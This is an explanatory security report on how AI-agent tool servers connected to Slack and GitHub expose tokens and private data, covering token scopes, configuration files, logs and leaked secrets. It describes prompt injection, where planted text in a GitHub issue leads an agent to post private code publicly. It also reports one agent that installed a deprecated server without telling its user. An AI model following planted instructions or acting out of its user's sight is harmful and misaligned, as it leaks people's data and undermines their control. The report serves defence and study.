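# How AI-agent tool servers connected to Slack and GitHub leak tokens and data

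## How an AI agent reaches Slack or GitHub through a tool server

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks actions, such as opening a file or posting a message, and ordinary software carries them out. The agent uses Slack, a workplace chat service, and GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code, through another program, called a tool server. The tool server gives the agent a list of available actions and performs the ones the model picks, using a token, a secret string that proves it is allowed access. Most tool servers today follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024.

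Tool servers matter for security because they hold tokens that often give access to private code or conversations. They also act on requests from a model that reads text written by strangers. Someone can steal a token, or the agent can send private data to the wrong place.

### The programs between the user and the platform

The user works in a host application, such as the desktop assistant Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. The host sends the user's words to the language model and acts on the model's replies. It contains one or more MCP clients, each of which maintains a connection to exactly one tool server, so an editor connected to both GitHub and Slack runs two clients. The tool server makes ordinary calls to the Slack or GitHub API, the interface the platform offers to programs.

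The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) assigns most of the responsibility for security to the host. The host decides which servers may connect, obtains the user's consent and keeps the full conversation. A tool server should receive only the information it needs and should not be able to see into other servers. However, the host combines the results from every server into the single body of text that the model reads, so a message fetched from Slack can end up in a call to a different server. Slack advises customers to think carefully before connecting other tool servers alongside its own.

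### Local and remote servers

A local tool server runs on the user's own computer. Under the Model Context Protocol's *stdio* transport (2026), the client launches the server as a subprocess, a separate program that the client can shut down. The two exchange messages over the subprocess's standard input and output, one message per line, and need no network connection. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, place such a server inside the same trust boundary as the host, which started it and has the only channel to it.

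A remote server runs on someone else's machine, and the client sends it web requests over HTTP. Zhou and colleagues point out that it therefore has all the security needs of an ordinary web application. *MCP server vulnerabilities*, by the security company PortSwigger, likewise describes an MCP server as a web API open to any client that can send it a request, not only to AI assistants. An attacker can call one without a language model, using only its address and, if the server checks for one, a valid token.

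GitHub publishes a server that users can run locally and also hosts a remote version. Slack hosts its official server at a single web address.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer has installed GitHub's tool server on a laptop and types "summarise the open issues in my repository" into a code editor. (A repository is a project's store of code. An issue is a discussion thread attached to it, where people report bugs or ask for features, and on a public repository outsiders can usually open one.)

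1. Setup comes before any request. The developer creates a personal access token on GitHub's website, a token that acts with some or all of the developer's own rights. GitHub (2026), in the README for its server, recommends keeping the token in an environment variable, a named value that a program receives from whatever started it. The host passes the value to the tool server at launch. The secret now exists in the running server and in whatever file or setting the host read it from.

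2. The client fetches the server's list of tools. One of them, `list_issues`, needs the name of a repository and its owner, and accepts an optional filter for open or closed issues. No secret moves at this step.

3. The host sends the model the developer's sentence together with the tool descriptions. The model replies with a structured request to run `list_issues` on that repository with the filter set to open. (If the model leaves the filter out, the server returns closed issues too.) The model has not received the token and has no need of it.

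4. The host checks the request against its own rules and may show the developer a dialog to approve it. The client then writes the request to the tool server as one line of text, again without a token. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of MCP security, describe this human approval as the primary and often the only line of defence against an agent's harmful actions.

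5. The tool server calls GitHub's API and attaches the token. GitHub checks what the token permits and returns the issues. The call carries no record of what the developer typed, so GitHub has no means of judging whether the developer wanted it.

6. The issues travel back through the client to the host, which adds them to the conversation, and the model writes its summary. Text by anyone who opened or commented on an issue now sits in the same conversation as the developer's own request.

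GitHub's remote server follows nearly the same sequence, but the host holds the token and attaches it to every request it sends to the server. The token therefore leaves the laptop at step 4, rather than at step 5 as in the local arrangement. In July 2026, GitHub (2026) described a browser login for its local server, so users no longer have to paste in a token by hand to set it up.

### The client token and the platform token

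This route can involve two credentials. A host application uses a client token to prove to a tool server that it is allowed to call that server. The tool server then uses a platform token to call Slack or GitHub. A local server normally needs only a platform token because, under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a server that communicates over standard input and output takes its credentials from its environment and skips the protocol's login procedure.

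Both tokens appear when an independent company runs a remote server that connects to its customers' GitHub or Slack accounts. The customer's editor holds a client token for the company's server, and the company stores a platform token for each customer. Zhou and colleagues could test the login flows of only 119 remote servers from a much larger set, and 81 of them connected to an outside service in this way. The 119 may not be typical of the full set.

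To keep the credentials apart, the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a tool server to reject any token that was not meant for it and never to forward a client token to the platform. If operators follow these rules, a client token copied from a user's editor works on one tool server but not directly on GitHub. This limits the damage only modestly, since the thief can still run every tool that the server offers to the token's owner.

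When the platform runs the tool server itself, the secret stored by the host can be, in effect, the platform token. According to GitHub's README, users can connect to the remote server with a personal access token, which also gives access to GitHub's ordinary API without going through a tool server. Slack's hosted server likewise works with Slack user tokens, whose permissions can include reading the history of private channels and sending messages in the user's name.

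Tokens of both kinds are usually bearer tokens, which means that a service grants access to whoever holds the string. The client puts the token in a header of each HTTP request, and the receiving service checks that the token is valid and what it permits, but generally not who sent it. Some services add a further check. Slack, for example, can reject calls from internet addresses outside a range that the app's owner has listed. Without such a check, a copied token works as well as the original. MCP requires the client to send its token with every request, and a server may cache or log what it receives, so copies can end up in several places. The protocol's security guidance notes that requests made with a stolen token appear legitimate to the receiving service, and it recommends tokens that expire quickly.

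OAuth is a standard that lets a user authorize one program to act for them on another service without giving it their password. When a code editor needs access to a remote tool server, it opens a login server's page in the browser. The user signs in there and approves a list of scopes, which are named permissions such as reading messages or writing to repositories. The login server sends the browser back to the editor with a short code, which the editor exchanges for a token that carries only the permissions the user approved. GitHub uses OAuth by default for its remote server. A tool server can use a similar procedure to get its platform token from Slack or GitHub. This creates two logins in a row, and the connection between them has proved easy to implement incorrectly.

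### Stolen tokens and misdirected data

Someone who steals a token can call Slack or GitHub from their own machine, without going through the agent, and do everything the token permits until it expires or someone revokes it. Revoking the token does not recover data the thief has already copied.

Data can also leak without the token being exposed. The tool server makes a valid call with a valid token, the platform returns private material, and the material then goes to someone who should not have it. In the simplest case, a remote server has no login check, so a stranger can send it a request and receive the data. Replacing the token does not fix this, because the server would use the new one to answer the next stranger.

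Prompt injection can lead an agent to the same result. An attacker places text in material the agent reads, and the agent follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. Gaire and colleagues list documents, emails and the outputs of other tools among the places where attackers put such text. The attack works because the model receives the user's request and the fetched material as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between instructions and information. In the example above, one of the open issues might contain a sentence telling the agent to copy a file from the developer's private repository into a public comment. If the developer's token covers both repositories, nothing on GitHub's side prevents this. According to GitHub's README, the tools for listing issues and posting comments both require the `repo` scope, so a token issued with that scope for reading issues can usually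 write comments as well.

Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy because someone who lacks its legitimate rights gets it to use those rights for their benefit. The term covers more than prompt injection. The MCP documents use it for a weakness in login flows that lets an attacker exploit a tool server's position between the user and an outside service to get a token without the user's consent.

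As that login attack shows, a deceived deputy can leak a token as well as data. GitHub (2025) warned that public READMEs, issues and comments can trick agents into including credentials in their tool calls. Its remote server now scans what agents send to public repositories and by default blocks any call in which it detects a secret, though most users can override the block.

### Misconfiguration, code faults and design limits

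A misconfiguration is a setting that the operator could have chosen differently. Zhou and colleagues found a customer-records server that its owner had meant for internal use but had left without a login. Anyone able to connect could query more than 5,000 records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. This looks like a clear misconfiguration, but the researchers also obtained a CVE number for it, which identifies an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Not everyone, then, distinguishes misconfigurations from vulnerabilities in the same way.

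A code fault is an error in the program itself rather than in its settings. PortSwigger, for example, describes a server that hides a tool from certain users but still runs it when they call it. The operator may have configured the server correctly and can do little except wait for a patch or switch it off.

A design limit is a problem that remains even when the settings are sensible and the code works as its developers intended. For example, a bearer token works for anyone who holds it, including a thief, and a model that reads issues has to read hostile ones too. The same problem can be a misconfiguration in one product and a design limit in another. Writing a token directly into a configuration file is a misconfiguration if the host application can read it from an environment variable instead. According to GitHub's README, however, some hosts, including the code editor Windsurf, require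 the token in the file, so their users have no better setting to choose. Missing logins can also fall into either category, because the MCP standard makes authorization optional and a server that lets everyone in can still conform to it.

Tokens or data can escape at five points along the route:

| Point of exposure | How the leak happens | What escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Stored secrets | Someone reads a token from a configuration file, a log or a code repository | The token |
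| The server's login check | A remote server asks for no login, or a faulty login flow admits the wrong person | Data, and in some login attacks a token |
| Content the agent reads | An issue, message or document carries planted instructions that the agent follows | Mostly data; a token if the agent can read one |
| Messages the agent posts | The agent writes private text where outsiders can read it, or into a link that the chat service then fetches to build a preview | Mostly data |
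| Companies that hold many tokens | An intruder breaks into a firm that stores platform tokens for its customers | Many customers' tokens at once, and the data they open |

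## What a Slack or GitHub token permits

How much damage a thief or a deceived agent can do with a token depends on the kind of token the tool server holds. On both Slack and GitHub, a token draws its rights from a person's or an app's account, and a list of scopes or permissions can narrow those rights but not add to them. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, a token with the scope for administering an organization (a shared account that owns a group's repositories) gives no administrative access unless its creator is an owner of that organization.

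### GitHub tokens

GitHub uses its older system of scopes for both classic personal access tokens and the tokens that OAuth apps receive when a user logs in through the browser. A scope applies to every repository the user can access, including those in any organization, and the user cannot limit it to individual repositories.

The `repo` scope matters most for tool servers. According to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, it gives full read and write access to code in public and private repositories. It also covers collaborators, invitations and webhooks, which are automatic messages GitHub sends to an outside address when something happens in a repository. Deleting a repository requires a separate scope. GitHub has read-only scopes for organization membership, projects and packages, but none for private code, so a classic token that lets an agent read private code also lets it change that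 code.

GitHub (2025) recommended OAuth to most users of its remote server, partly because it "avoids overprivileged tokens". OAuth does limit some access, because the server requests further scopes only when a tool needs them (GitHub, 2026). A user who never uses projects, for example, never grants access to them. But most repository tools need `repo`, even for reading, and once the user approves it, an OAuth app's token permits about as much as a classic token with the same scope. There are a few exceptions, such as the tools for reading code-scanning alerts, which need only `security_events`.

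Fine-grained personal access tokens work differently. The developer picks one owner, either a user or an organization, then all or some of that owner's repositories, and then a level of access for each permission. A token can read the code in a single private repository and do nothing else there. (It can also read every public repository on GitHub, as all fine-grained tokens can.)

Even these permissions are fairly broad. Formal's *Pulling on the thread of MCP risks* gives the example of a bot that commits a security fix and opens a pull request, a proposed change that someone normally reviews before it joins the main code. The bot needs write access to the repository's contents, which also allows it to merge pull requests. Formal has an interest in pointing this out because it sells a proxy that adds finer controls, but a developer cannot give a token permission to commit without also letting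 it merge.

An installation access token belongs to a GitHub App, a registered program that acts under its own identity. An organization owner or a repository administrator installs the app on certain repositories, and the app then requests tokens that last one hour. The app can restrict each token to up to 500 named repositories and to some of the app's permissions. If it specifies neither, the token covers everything the installation covers, despite its short life. GitHub Apps can also act for a person, using a token that expires after eight hours by default and a refresh token that lasts six months.

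| Token | Repositories reached | Read and write rights | Lifetime | Who can revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic personal access token | Every repository the user can reach | Set by scopes; `repo` gives both together | No expiry unless the user sets one | The user |
| Fine-grained personal access token | All or some repositories of one owner, plus read access to public ones | Chosen separately for each permission | Up to a year, or no expiry | The user or an owner of the organization |
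| OAuth app token | Every repository the user can reach, unless an organization blocks the app | Same scopes as a classic token | Long-lived, with no fixed end | The user or the app's owner |
| GitHub App installation token | Those the installation covers, or a named subset | The app's permissions, or a subset | One hour | The app's owner; organization owners can uninstall the app |

GitHub also revokes personal access tokens and OAuth tokens that nobody has used for a year, and any that someone pushes to a public repository. Besides the people in the table, anyone who has the text of a personal access token or an OAuth token can disable it. GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation* explains that no login is required, so that anyone who finds a leaked token can report it and have it disabled. Installation tokens are not on the list of types this service accepts.

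Organizations have less control over classic tokens than over fine-grained ones. According to GitHub's reference on credential types, an organization owner cannot see which classic tokens members hold. The owner can bar all classic tokens from the organization or, on the enterprise plan with single sign-on, withdraw a particular token's authorization. Owners can view and revoke fine-grained tokens individually, but a revoked fine-grained token can still read the organization's public resources, and any SSH keys (another type of credential) created with it continue to work.

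### Counting repository-hours

A rough way to compare tokens is to multiply the number of private repositories each one can access by the number of hours it remains valid. If a developer with 12 private repositories connects a tool server to GitHub with a token that covers all 12 and never expires, the token exposes 12 × 8,760 = 105,120 repository-hours over a year. A token for one repository exposes 30 × 24 = 720 repository-hours if it lasts 30 days, and 1 if it lasts an hour.

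A classic token with no expiry date could give the developer in this example the largest figure. GitHub's rule about unused tokens would not help, since a tool server in regular use keeps its token active. The middle figure fits a fine-grained token, which expires after 30 days if created through a pre-filled GitHub link, unless the link specifies another period. An installation token restricted to one repository gives the smallest figure.

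Cutting the repositories from 12 to one while leaving the token permanent reduces the total to 8,760. Keeping all 12 and limiting the token to 30 days reduces it to 8,640. By this count, a developer who can change only one of the two settings gains about equally from either.

The count omits a lot, most importantly write access. A token that can only read one repository scores the same as one that can rewrite its code, though the second could let an attacker plant malicious code in software that other people install. An attacker who uses the `repo` scope to add a collaborator or a webhook may also keep receiving private material after the developer revokes the token.

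Hours are also a poor measure of what a thief needs, since copying a typical repository takes minutes. A shorter lifetime mostly reduces the chance that a token found in an old file or log still works. A tool server that requests new one-hour tokens all day nearly always holds a valid one, so an intruder who controls the server gains much more than the figure of 1 suggests. The count also gives an abandoned experiment the same weight as a company's main product.

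### Slack tokens

Slack tokens differ mainly in whose membership determines what they can access. A bot token, which begins with `xoxb-`, belongs to an app's bot account in a workspace, the shared space that holds an organization's members and channels. A user token, which begins with `xoxp-`, represents a person. According to Slack's *conversations.history method*, the reference for the call that fetches past messages, a bot token gives access only to conversations the bot belongs to, while a user token gives access to every private conversation the user belongs to and all public channels, including those the user has never joined.

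Slack treats a call made with a user token as if the user had made it. Slack's *Tokens* describes such a token as representing the user's own access to channels, conversations and other members, and whatever the app posts with it appears under the user's name. A bot starts with no channels, and someone has to invite it to each one. If an engineer invites a bot to three project channels, an agent with the bot's token can read the history of those three. With the engineer's own token, it could also read her messages to her manager and the private channel where her team discusses a job candidate, even if the other people in those conversations had not authorized anything.

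Scopes also limit what a token can read. Slack has four for message history: `channels:history` for public channels, `groups:history` for private ones, `im:history` for direct messages and `mpim:history` for group direct messages. A user token exposes everything its owner can read only if the app has obtained all four. A scope's reach also depends on the token type, which its name doesn't indicate. Slack's *channels:history scope* describes access to public channels "that your Slack app has been added to", but with a user token the scope covers any public channel.

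Search is the main exception to the rule that a bot reads only the channels it belongs to. According to Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API*, an app with a bot token can search all public channels in the workspace. Each search also needs an action token, a string that Slack sends to the app when someone messages or mentions it, so a thief with only the bot token cannot search this way. Searching private channels or direct messages requires a user token but no action token.

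Slack used to cover all of these searches with a single scope, `search:read`. When it launched its official tool server in February 2026, Slack (2026) announced that this search method had moved to separate scopes for public channels, private channels, direct messages and group direct messages. Only the public-channel scope is required, and the user has to consent to the others. Slack also limits results by where the user calls the app. From a public channel, the search returns only public material, even if the user has granted more access. An agent in a code editor calls Slack from outside any channel, so this protection does not seem to help there.

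Slack also issues workflow tokens to automated processes that run inside the platform. These tokens last at most 15 minutes and can sometimes give access to a private channel the bot has not joined, if the person who started the workflow is a member of that channel.

Some community-built tool servers avoid Slack's app system by reusing the login from the user's browser, which consists of a token that begins with `xoxc-` and a cookie value that begins with `xoxd-`. The developer aaronsb (2026), in *Slack MCP*, advertises one such server as "No OAuth apps, no bot permissions, no admin approval required". It can search, read and post as the user, and its reading does not trigger read receipts. Scopes don't restrict a browser session, so the agent can do anything the user can do in Slack that the server's tools support, and someone who steals the token and cookie can do the same without being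 limited to those tools.

Another community server, developed by korotovsky, accepts a user token, a bot token or a browser session. Its *Authentication Setup* recommends either token as more secure than a browser session. If an operator supplies more than one credential, the server uses the user token first, then the bot token, then the session. If an operator adds a bot token to reduce the agent's access but forgets to remove the user token, the server therefore keeps using the user token and the agent's access stays the same.

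| Token | Channels | Direct messages | Search | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot token | Those the bot has joined | Those that include the bot | All public channels, with an action token | No expiry by default |
| User token | All public channels, and private ones the user has joined | All of the user's | Whatever the user can read, subject to scopes and consent | No expiry by default; ends if the user's account does |
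| Browser session token | Same as the user | All of the user's | Same as the user | Until the session ends |

An app's developer can turn on token rotation, which replaces a permanent token with one that lasts 12 hours and a refresh token for obtaining the next. Rotation is off in Slack's sample configuration for developers trying its tool server, and in korotovsky's sample configuration. An administrator can end an app's access by removing the app. Otherwise, a bot token keeps working after the person who installed the app leaves. *Bot and user tokens explained* (Ussery, 2026) presents this as an advantage for long-running automations, and Ussery, an engineer at Slack, recommends bot tokens for most features. However, a forgotten bot token can also remain valid for years.

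A browser session has no separate app for an administrator to remove. Administrators can instead sign the member out or, as Slack's *Manage session duration* explains, limit how long all members stay signed in. A new limit takes effect gradually. If an administrator sets a seven-day limit, Slack ends the existing sessions at random over the following week.

### The scopes that tool servers request

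Slack lists all four history scopes and all four message-search scopes on the user token for the full set of reading and searching tools on its official server. Sending a message requires `chat:write`, and files, shared documents and member profiles have further scopes. An app can leave out some of these. For example, one that only answers questions about public channels could omit every scope for private channels and direct messages.

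Korotovsky's setup guide includes a ready-made configuration with 15 user scopes. They let a token read the history of every type of conversation, search, post as the user, start direct messages and manage user groups. An older server from the Model Context Protocol project uses a bot token and needs far less access. According to the educational site VIPS, that server needs at least five scopes, which let it list public channels, read their history, post, look up users and add reactions. Access to private channels and direct messages is optional.

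The README for GitHub's server lists three "minimum scopes": `repo`, `read:packages` and `read:org`. The `read:packages` scope gives access to Docker images, which many people use to run the server. The README also advises granting only necessary permissions, yet `repo` includes write access to every private repository the developer can change.

### Why developers choose broad tokens

Many developers follow the setup guide. Glama's *Install GitHub MCP Server in OpenAI Codex*, a copy of GitHub's instructions for connecting OpenAI's coding agent, lists `repo` first among the "minimal useful scopes". It advises readers to add a scope only when a request fails for lack of permission. But for a failed login, it tells them to create a new token and make sure that `repo` is present, so a developer who began with a narrower scope ends up with the broad one after a login fails.

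Narrow tokens also cause confusing failures, and on GitHub the symptom depends on the type of token. When GitHub's server starts, it checks the scopes of a classic token and hides the tools that the token cannot use. The developer sees no error, but the agent seems unable to do something the documentation describes. With a fine-grained token, the server shows every tool, and the failure appears only when GitHub's API rejects a call.

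A fine-grained token may fail even with the right permissions. If an organization requires approval for these tokens, a new one can read only public resources until an administrator reviews it, so it appears to work but cannot find the company's code. Fine-grained tokens also cannot access several organizations at once, and outside collaborators cannot use them to contribute to the repositories they were invited to. GitHub describes these two gaps as temporary, but for now developers who need such access must use a classic token or a different kind of login. Someone who works for two clients could create a fine-grained token for each, but a single classic token that covers both is less trouble.

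Slack returns an error when a bot tries to access a channel it has not been invited to, even if its token has every correct scope. The API has different error codes for a missing scope, a bot outside the channel and an invalid channel, and changing the scopes fixes only the first. Korotovsky's server also cannot offer its message-search tool with a bot token, because the older Slack search method it uses does not accept bot tokens. A user token avoids both problems once its owner approves it.

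User tokens are also hard to replace later. Ussery notes that a developer can add user scopes to a bot-based app later, but moving an app from user tokens to bot tokens requires every user to authorize it again. A team that builds a prototype with user tokens therefore has a reason to keep them when the prototype becomes a product.

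## Tokens left in configuration files, logs and code repositories

A developer who connects an agent to GitHub or Slack through a local tool server usually stores the token in a configuration file that the host application reads when it starts. The file is plain text, so anyone who can read it can copy the token. Copies also tend to end up in backups, in logs and sometimes in a public code repository.

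### A typical configuration file

In Glama's *Install GitHub MCP Server in Claude Applications*, another copy of GitHub's setup instructions, users of Claude Desktop add an entry like this to a file called `claude_desktop_config.json`:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "github": {
      "env": {
        "GITHUB_PERSONAL_ACCESS_TOKEN": "YOUR_GITHUB_PAT"
      },
      "command": "docker",
      "args": ["run", "--rm", "-i",
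               "-e", "GITHUB_PERSONAL_ACCESS_TOKEN",
               "ghcr.io/github/github-mcp-server"]
    }
  }
}
```

The `command` and `args` lines start the tool server inside Docker, a program that runs software in an isolated container. The `-e` flag passes an environment variable into the container, and the `env` block sets its value. When the developer replaces `YOUR_GITHUB_PAT` with a real token, the server receives it through an environment variable, as GitHub recommends, but the token is also stored on disk in plain text.

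Some hosts let developers keep the token out of the configuration file. GitHub's README includes a version of the entry in which the value is `${input:github_token}`, so the editor asks for the token and the developer can share the file safely. In *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*, Oliveira and Fiser of the security company Trend Micro found no way to make Claude Desktop refer to a secret kept in the operating system's encrypted store. They wrote a script that fetches the secret and then starts the server.

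### Copies on the developer's machine

In April 2025 the security company Trail of Bits examined how several AI applications store credentials. Its *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* includes a listing from a Mac on which Claude Desktop's configuration file had the permissions `-rw-r--r--`, which let the owner read and change the file and every other account read it.

Trail of Bits concluded that any user or process on the computer could read the tokens in the file. Other users may not be able to, because they also need permission to pass through each folder above it. A program running under the developer's own account could read the file even if the permissions shut everyone else out. Tighter permissions therefore help on a shared computer but do little against malware. Trail of Bits recommends them only as a last resort and prefers the operating system's encrypted store.

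Malware can look for these files because their locations are predictable. The Shai-Hulud worm spread through npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, and collected secrets from machines that installed an infected package. GitGuardian, which sells tools for detecting secrets, rescanned the data that the worm's second version had gathered from 6,943 machines. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) describes finding 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, including editor settings, shell profiles and tool caches. A developer who deletes a token from one file may leave several copies behind.

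A tool server can bring malware onto the machine it runs on. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes a server on an administrator's workstation that was set to use one fixed release. James Lagermann of the security company Corelight found that over five weeks it had still run with 15 different sets of dependencies, the outside packages it relies on. Corelight reviewed 35 servers and found that the recommended installation for 23 of them fetches dependencies from a public registry at every launch, installation or image build. If an attacker has taken over one of those packages, the malicious code runs with the server's access. In June 2026, a variant of the Shai-Hulud malware infected MCP-themed Python packages and targeted the keys of AI coding assistants.

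Backups create more copies of these tokens. Trail of Bits warns that backup software may upload configuration files to cloud storage, where the provider can read them, and so can other people if the storage is misconfigured. Host applications can also keep backups. Anthropic documents that Claude Code, its coding agent, stores a user's tool-server settings in `~/.claude.json` and retains the five most recent backups of its configuration files. A token that the developer has removed from the current file could therefore remain in a backup.

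Some developers type the token into the chat and let the model pass it to the tool server. Superargs, a program that wraps other tool servers, works this way. The model does not normally need the token, and a malicious tool server may be able to steal it from the conversation. The host may also save the conversation to disk. Trail of Bits found that the code editors Cursor and Windsurf stored their conversation logs with the same permissions as Claude Desktop's configuration file.

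A community-built server for Figma, a design tool, accepted a token through a tool call and then saved it to a file that other accounts could read and, on some systems, change. An attacker who could change the file could replace the token with one for their own Figma account, which would then receive the victim's designs.

No one appears to have published a follow-up on whether Claude Desktop, Cursor and Windsurf have tightened these permissions since April 2025. Developers who use Cursor can avoid storing tokens in the file, but they have to set this up themselves. 1Password, which makes a password manager, describes how to start Cursor's tool server with a token fetched from a 1Password vault at launch.

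### Tokens that servers write to their own logs

A fault in a tool server's code can expose a token even if the developer stores it carefully. In *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched for such faults in the source code of 10,655 servers from GitHub and several public registries. One server wrote a whole request header, including its bearer token, to a debug log. Another printed its authentication key to standard output. A local server also uses standard output to communicate with the host application, so the key could end up in the host's logs.

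The researchers used static analysis, which examines code without running it. Their analyzer first marks sources of sensitive data, such as a variable named `api_key`, and sinks, where data becomes visible, such as a log statement, an outgoing web request or a tool's result. It then checks whether a value can pass from a source to a sink through assignments, function calls and object fields. It tries to discard false positives, such as code that logs only the length of a secret.

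The tool flagged 1,317 servers, or 12.4%. Many of them broke more than one of its six rules:

| What the rule looks for | Servers flagged |
|---|---|
| The code prints or logs a credential | 1,110 |
| The code prints or logs personal data, such as an email address | 628 |
| The code contains a secret as literal text | 293 |
| A sensitive value reaches a web request or a tool's result | 43 |
| The code reads a sensitive file, such as a private key | 18 |
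| The contents of a sensitive file reach a web request or a tool's result | 10 |

Yan and colleagues checked 200 of the flagged servers by hand and confirmed leaks in 192. They also reported no false negatives, but they sampled only servers that the tool had flagged, so the check could not show how many leaks the tool had missed.

Yan and colleagues also define a leak too broadly. In one of their examples, a server reads a key for the Brave search service from its environment and puts it in the header of its requests. They count this as a leak because the key leaves the machine and the remote service might log or misuse it. But servers normally authenticate this way. GitHub's tool server does the same whenever it lists issues, so under this definition every server that logs in with a bearer token leaks it. A key in a header would be a better sign of a leak if the request went to a service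 that should not receive the key, or travelled over an unencrypted connection.

This problem hardly affects the headline figure. The rule for keys in web requests flagged only 43 servers, and some of those may have real leaks. Removing all 43 would still leave at least 1,274 flagged servers, or 12.0%. Forty-three is surprisingly low, given how many tool servers must send a key to an outside service, so the detection tool probably detects few of the cases that the definition covers.

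Yan and colleagues warn most strongly that a secret can end up in a tool's result or error message, which the host then passes to the model without any obvious outgoing request in the server's code. The results give less support to this warning, because the two rules that cover this route flagged at most 53 servers between them, about 0.5% of the total, and also count ordinary web requests.

Logging is much more common. About one server in ten prints or logs something that the tool identifies as a credential. Some servers log tokens only when the operator turns on debug logging. A token in a local log leaks only if other people can read the log, for example because a company collects logs from many machines in one system.

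### What setup guides recommend

Most developers' configuration files are private, so nobody has a direct count of how many contain tokens. Two security companies instead looked at how tool servers are designed to receive tokens.

Oliveira and Fiser collected the source code of 19,402 servers and found that 9,294 (48%) recommend a `.env` file, a text file of named values that a program loads when it starts. The alternative they describe is to write the secret directly into the JSON configuration. They consider both insecure because each puts several secrets in one plain-text file. Using a `.env` file does not necessarily leak those secrets, however, because the file can stay on a well-protected laptop, and a developer can keep it out of a repository while sharing the rest of the configuration.

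*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) reports a study of 5,205 GitHub repositories by the security company Astrix. The researchers downloaded only each project's README and had a language model classify the credentials it mentioned. By this count, 53% of servers rely on static credentials, which are generally long-lived API keys or access tokens, and 8.5% use OAuth. The model could not classify the credentials of another 26.4%. Among servers that use API keys, 79% read them from environment variables, but the key may also be stored in a file, as the GitHub example shows.

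These percentages are less precise than they look. Skverer writes that about 30% of the downloaded repositories turned out not to contain real tool servers, so the results may describe about 3,700 servers rather than 5,205. The search also favored popular projects. But even if every unclassified server used OAuth, OAuth's share would rise only to about 35%, still well below the 53% for static credentials.

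Skverer traces the habit to the first sample servers for the protocol, including one for GitHub that accepted classic personal access tokens. The maintainers archived these servers in May 2025 and no longer fix them, but developers and coding agents still install them. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) reports that the old GitHub server had 185,239 downloads in a single week. The security company Glow Labs studied sessions in which an agent installed or suggested an outdated server, and in 98% of them the agent appeared to have picked the name from the model's training data. In one session, the agent looked up the package, read that it was deprecated, and installed it without telling the user.

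GitGuardian also blames setup guides, and found popular ones in which keys go in the JSON file that developers commit to a repository or in the command that starts the server.

### Tokens in public repositories

GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub in 2025. Of these, 2,117 (8.8%) worked when GitGuardian tested them at the time of detection. Some of the others may have worked too, because GitGuardian has no automatic test for many kinds of secret. Owners may have since revoked some of the 2,117.

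According to Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files*, Hush Security searched public repositories in September 2026 for the configuration filenames that the main coding agents use and analyzed about 82,000 files. It found a literal secret in 12% of the credential slots, the places where a credential belongs, such as the value after `GITHUB_PERSONAL_ACCESS_TOKEN` in the example above. The rest were empty or held something else, such as a placeholder or a reference to an environment variable.

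Hush identified secrets partly by known formats, such as the prefixes that many companies put on their tokens, and partly by Shannon entropy, a measure of randomness. The entropy of a string is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of the string that each distinct character makes up. Eight identical characters score 0 bits, and eight different ones score 3. A long string with a high score was probably generated by a machine. Entropy can't show whether a secret still works, and Hush did not try to log in with the secrets, so an unknown number may no longer work.

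GitHub's search leaves out forks (copies of a project under another account) and limits the results of each query, so Hush treats its figures as a minimum. This is reasonable for the number of exposed secrets, but the 12% could be too high or too low for configuration files in general, because the sample included only published files. Private files may well contain literal secrets more often, since developers have a good reason not to publish a file that holds a real token.

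Neither company's figures show how many users of tool servers have leaked a token. Trend Micro, Astrix, GitGuardian and Hush all sell products meant to reduce the problem they measured. This gives them a reason to present a risky setup guide or an untested string as a serious exposure, though it does not make their counts wrong.

Few of the working secrets seem to belong to GitHub or Slack. GitGuardian found that the five most common types of working secret in MCP configuration files were Google API keys (19.2%), PostgreSQL database connection strings (14%), and keys for the web services Firecrawl (11.9%), Perplexity (11.2%) and Brave Search (11%). Its full report gives no share for GitHub or Slack tokens, but since neither is in the top five, each can account for at most 11%, or about 230 working secrets.

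GitHub automatically revokes tokens pushed to public repositories, which probably keeps these numbers down. According to Microsoft's *What is secret scanning?*, GitHub also checks ordinary pushes to public repositories and by default blocks secrets it recognizes. A survey of public files will therefore find few working GitHub tokens even if developers leak them often. Similarly, Slack's *Proactive measures against password breaches and cookie hijacking* explains that the company has searched the internet for exposed Slack tokens since 2016 and invalidates any it finds.

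The data from the Shai-Hulud worm fits this explanation. Of the at least 3,760 working secrets on the infected machines, 1,071 (about 28%) were GitHub tokens. The comparison is rough, since the secrets did not come only from tool servers and 59% of the machines were automated build systems, which often need access to GitHub. But it suggests that working GitHub tokens are common in places where GitHub does not look for them.

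GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. GitHub automatically revokes exposed tokens only when they appear in public material, so a token committed to a private repository can keep working. Anyone with access to the repository can then use it, including colleagues with fewer rights than the token's owner.

### Secrets saved with approved commands

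Tokens also collect in files where coding agents save command approvals. Claude Code asks for permission before it runs most shell commands. According to Anthropic's documentation, it saves standing approvals, such as "Yes, and don't ask again", in `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project folder. If Claude Code saves the exact command and the command contains a token, it saves the token too. This can happen without any tool server, for example when an agent calls GitHub's API directly from the command line.

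In November 2026 the security company Apiiro reported finding 104,185 of these files on public GitHub. iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* reports that 1,122 of them contained at least one real secret, with 1,379 different secrets in all. Of those secrets, 42 (3%) were GitHub, GitLab or npm tokens. Apiiro did not test whether the secrets worked, though one organization confirmed that its key had been live.

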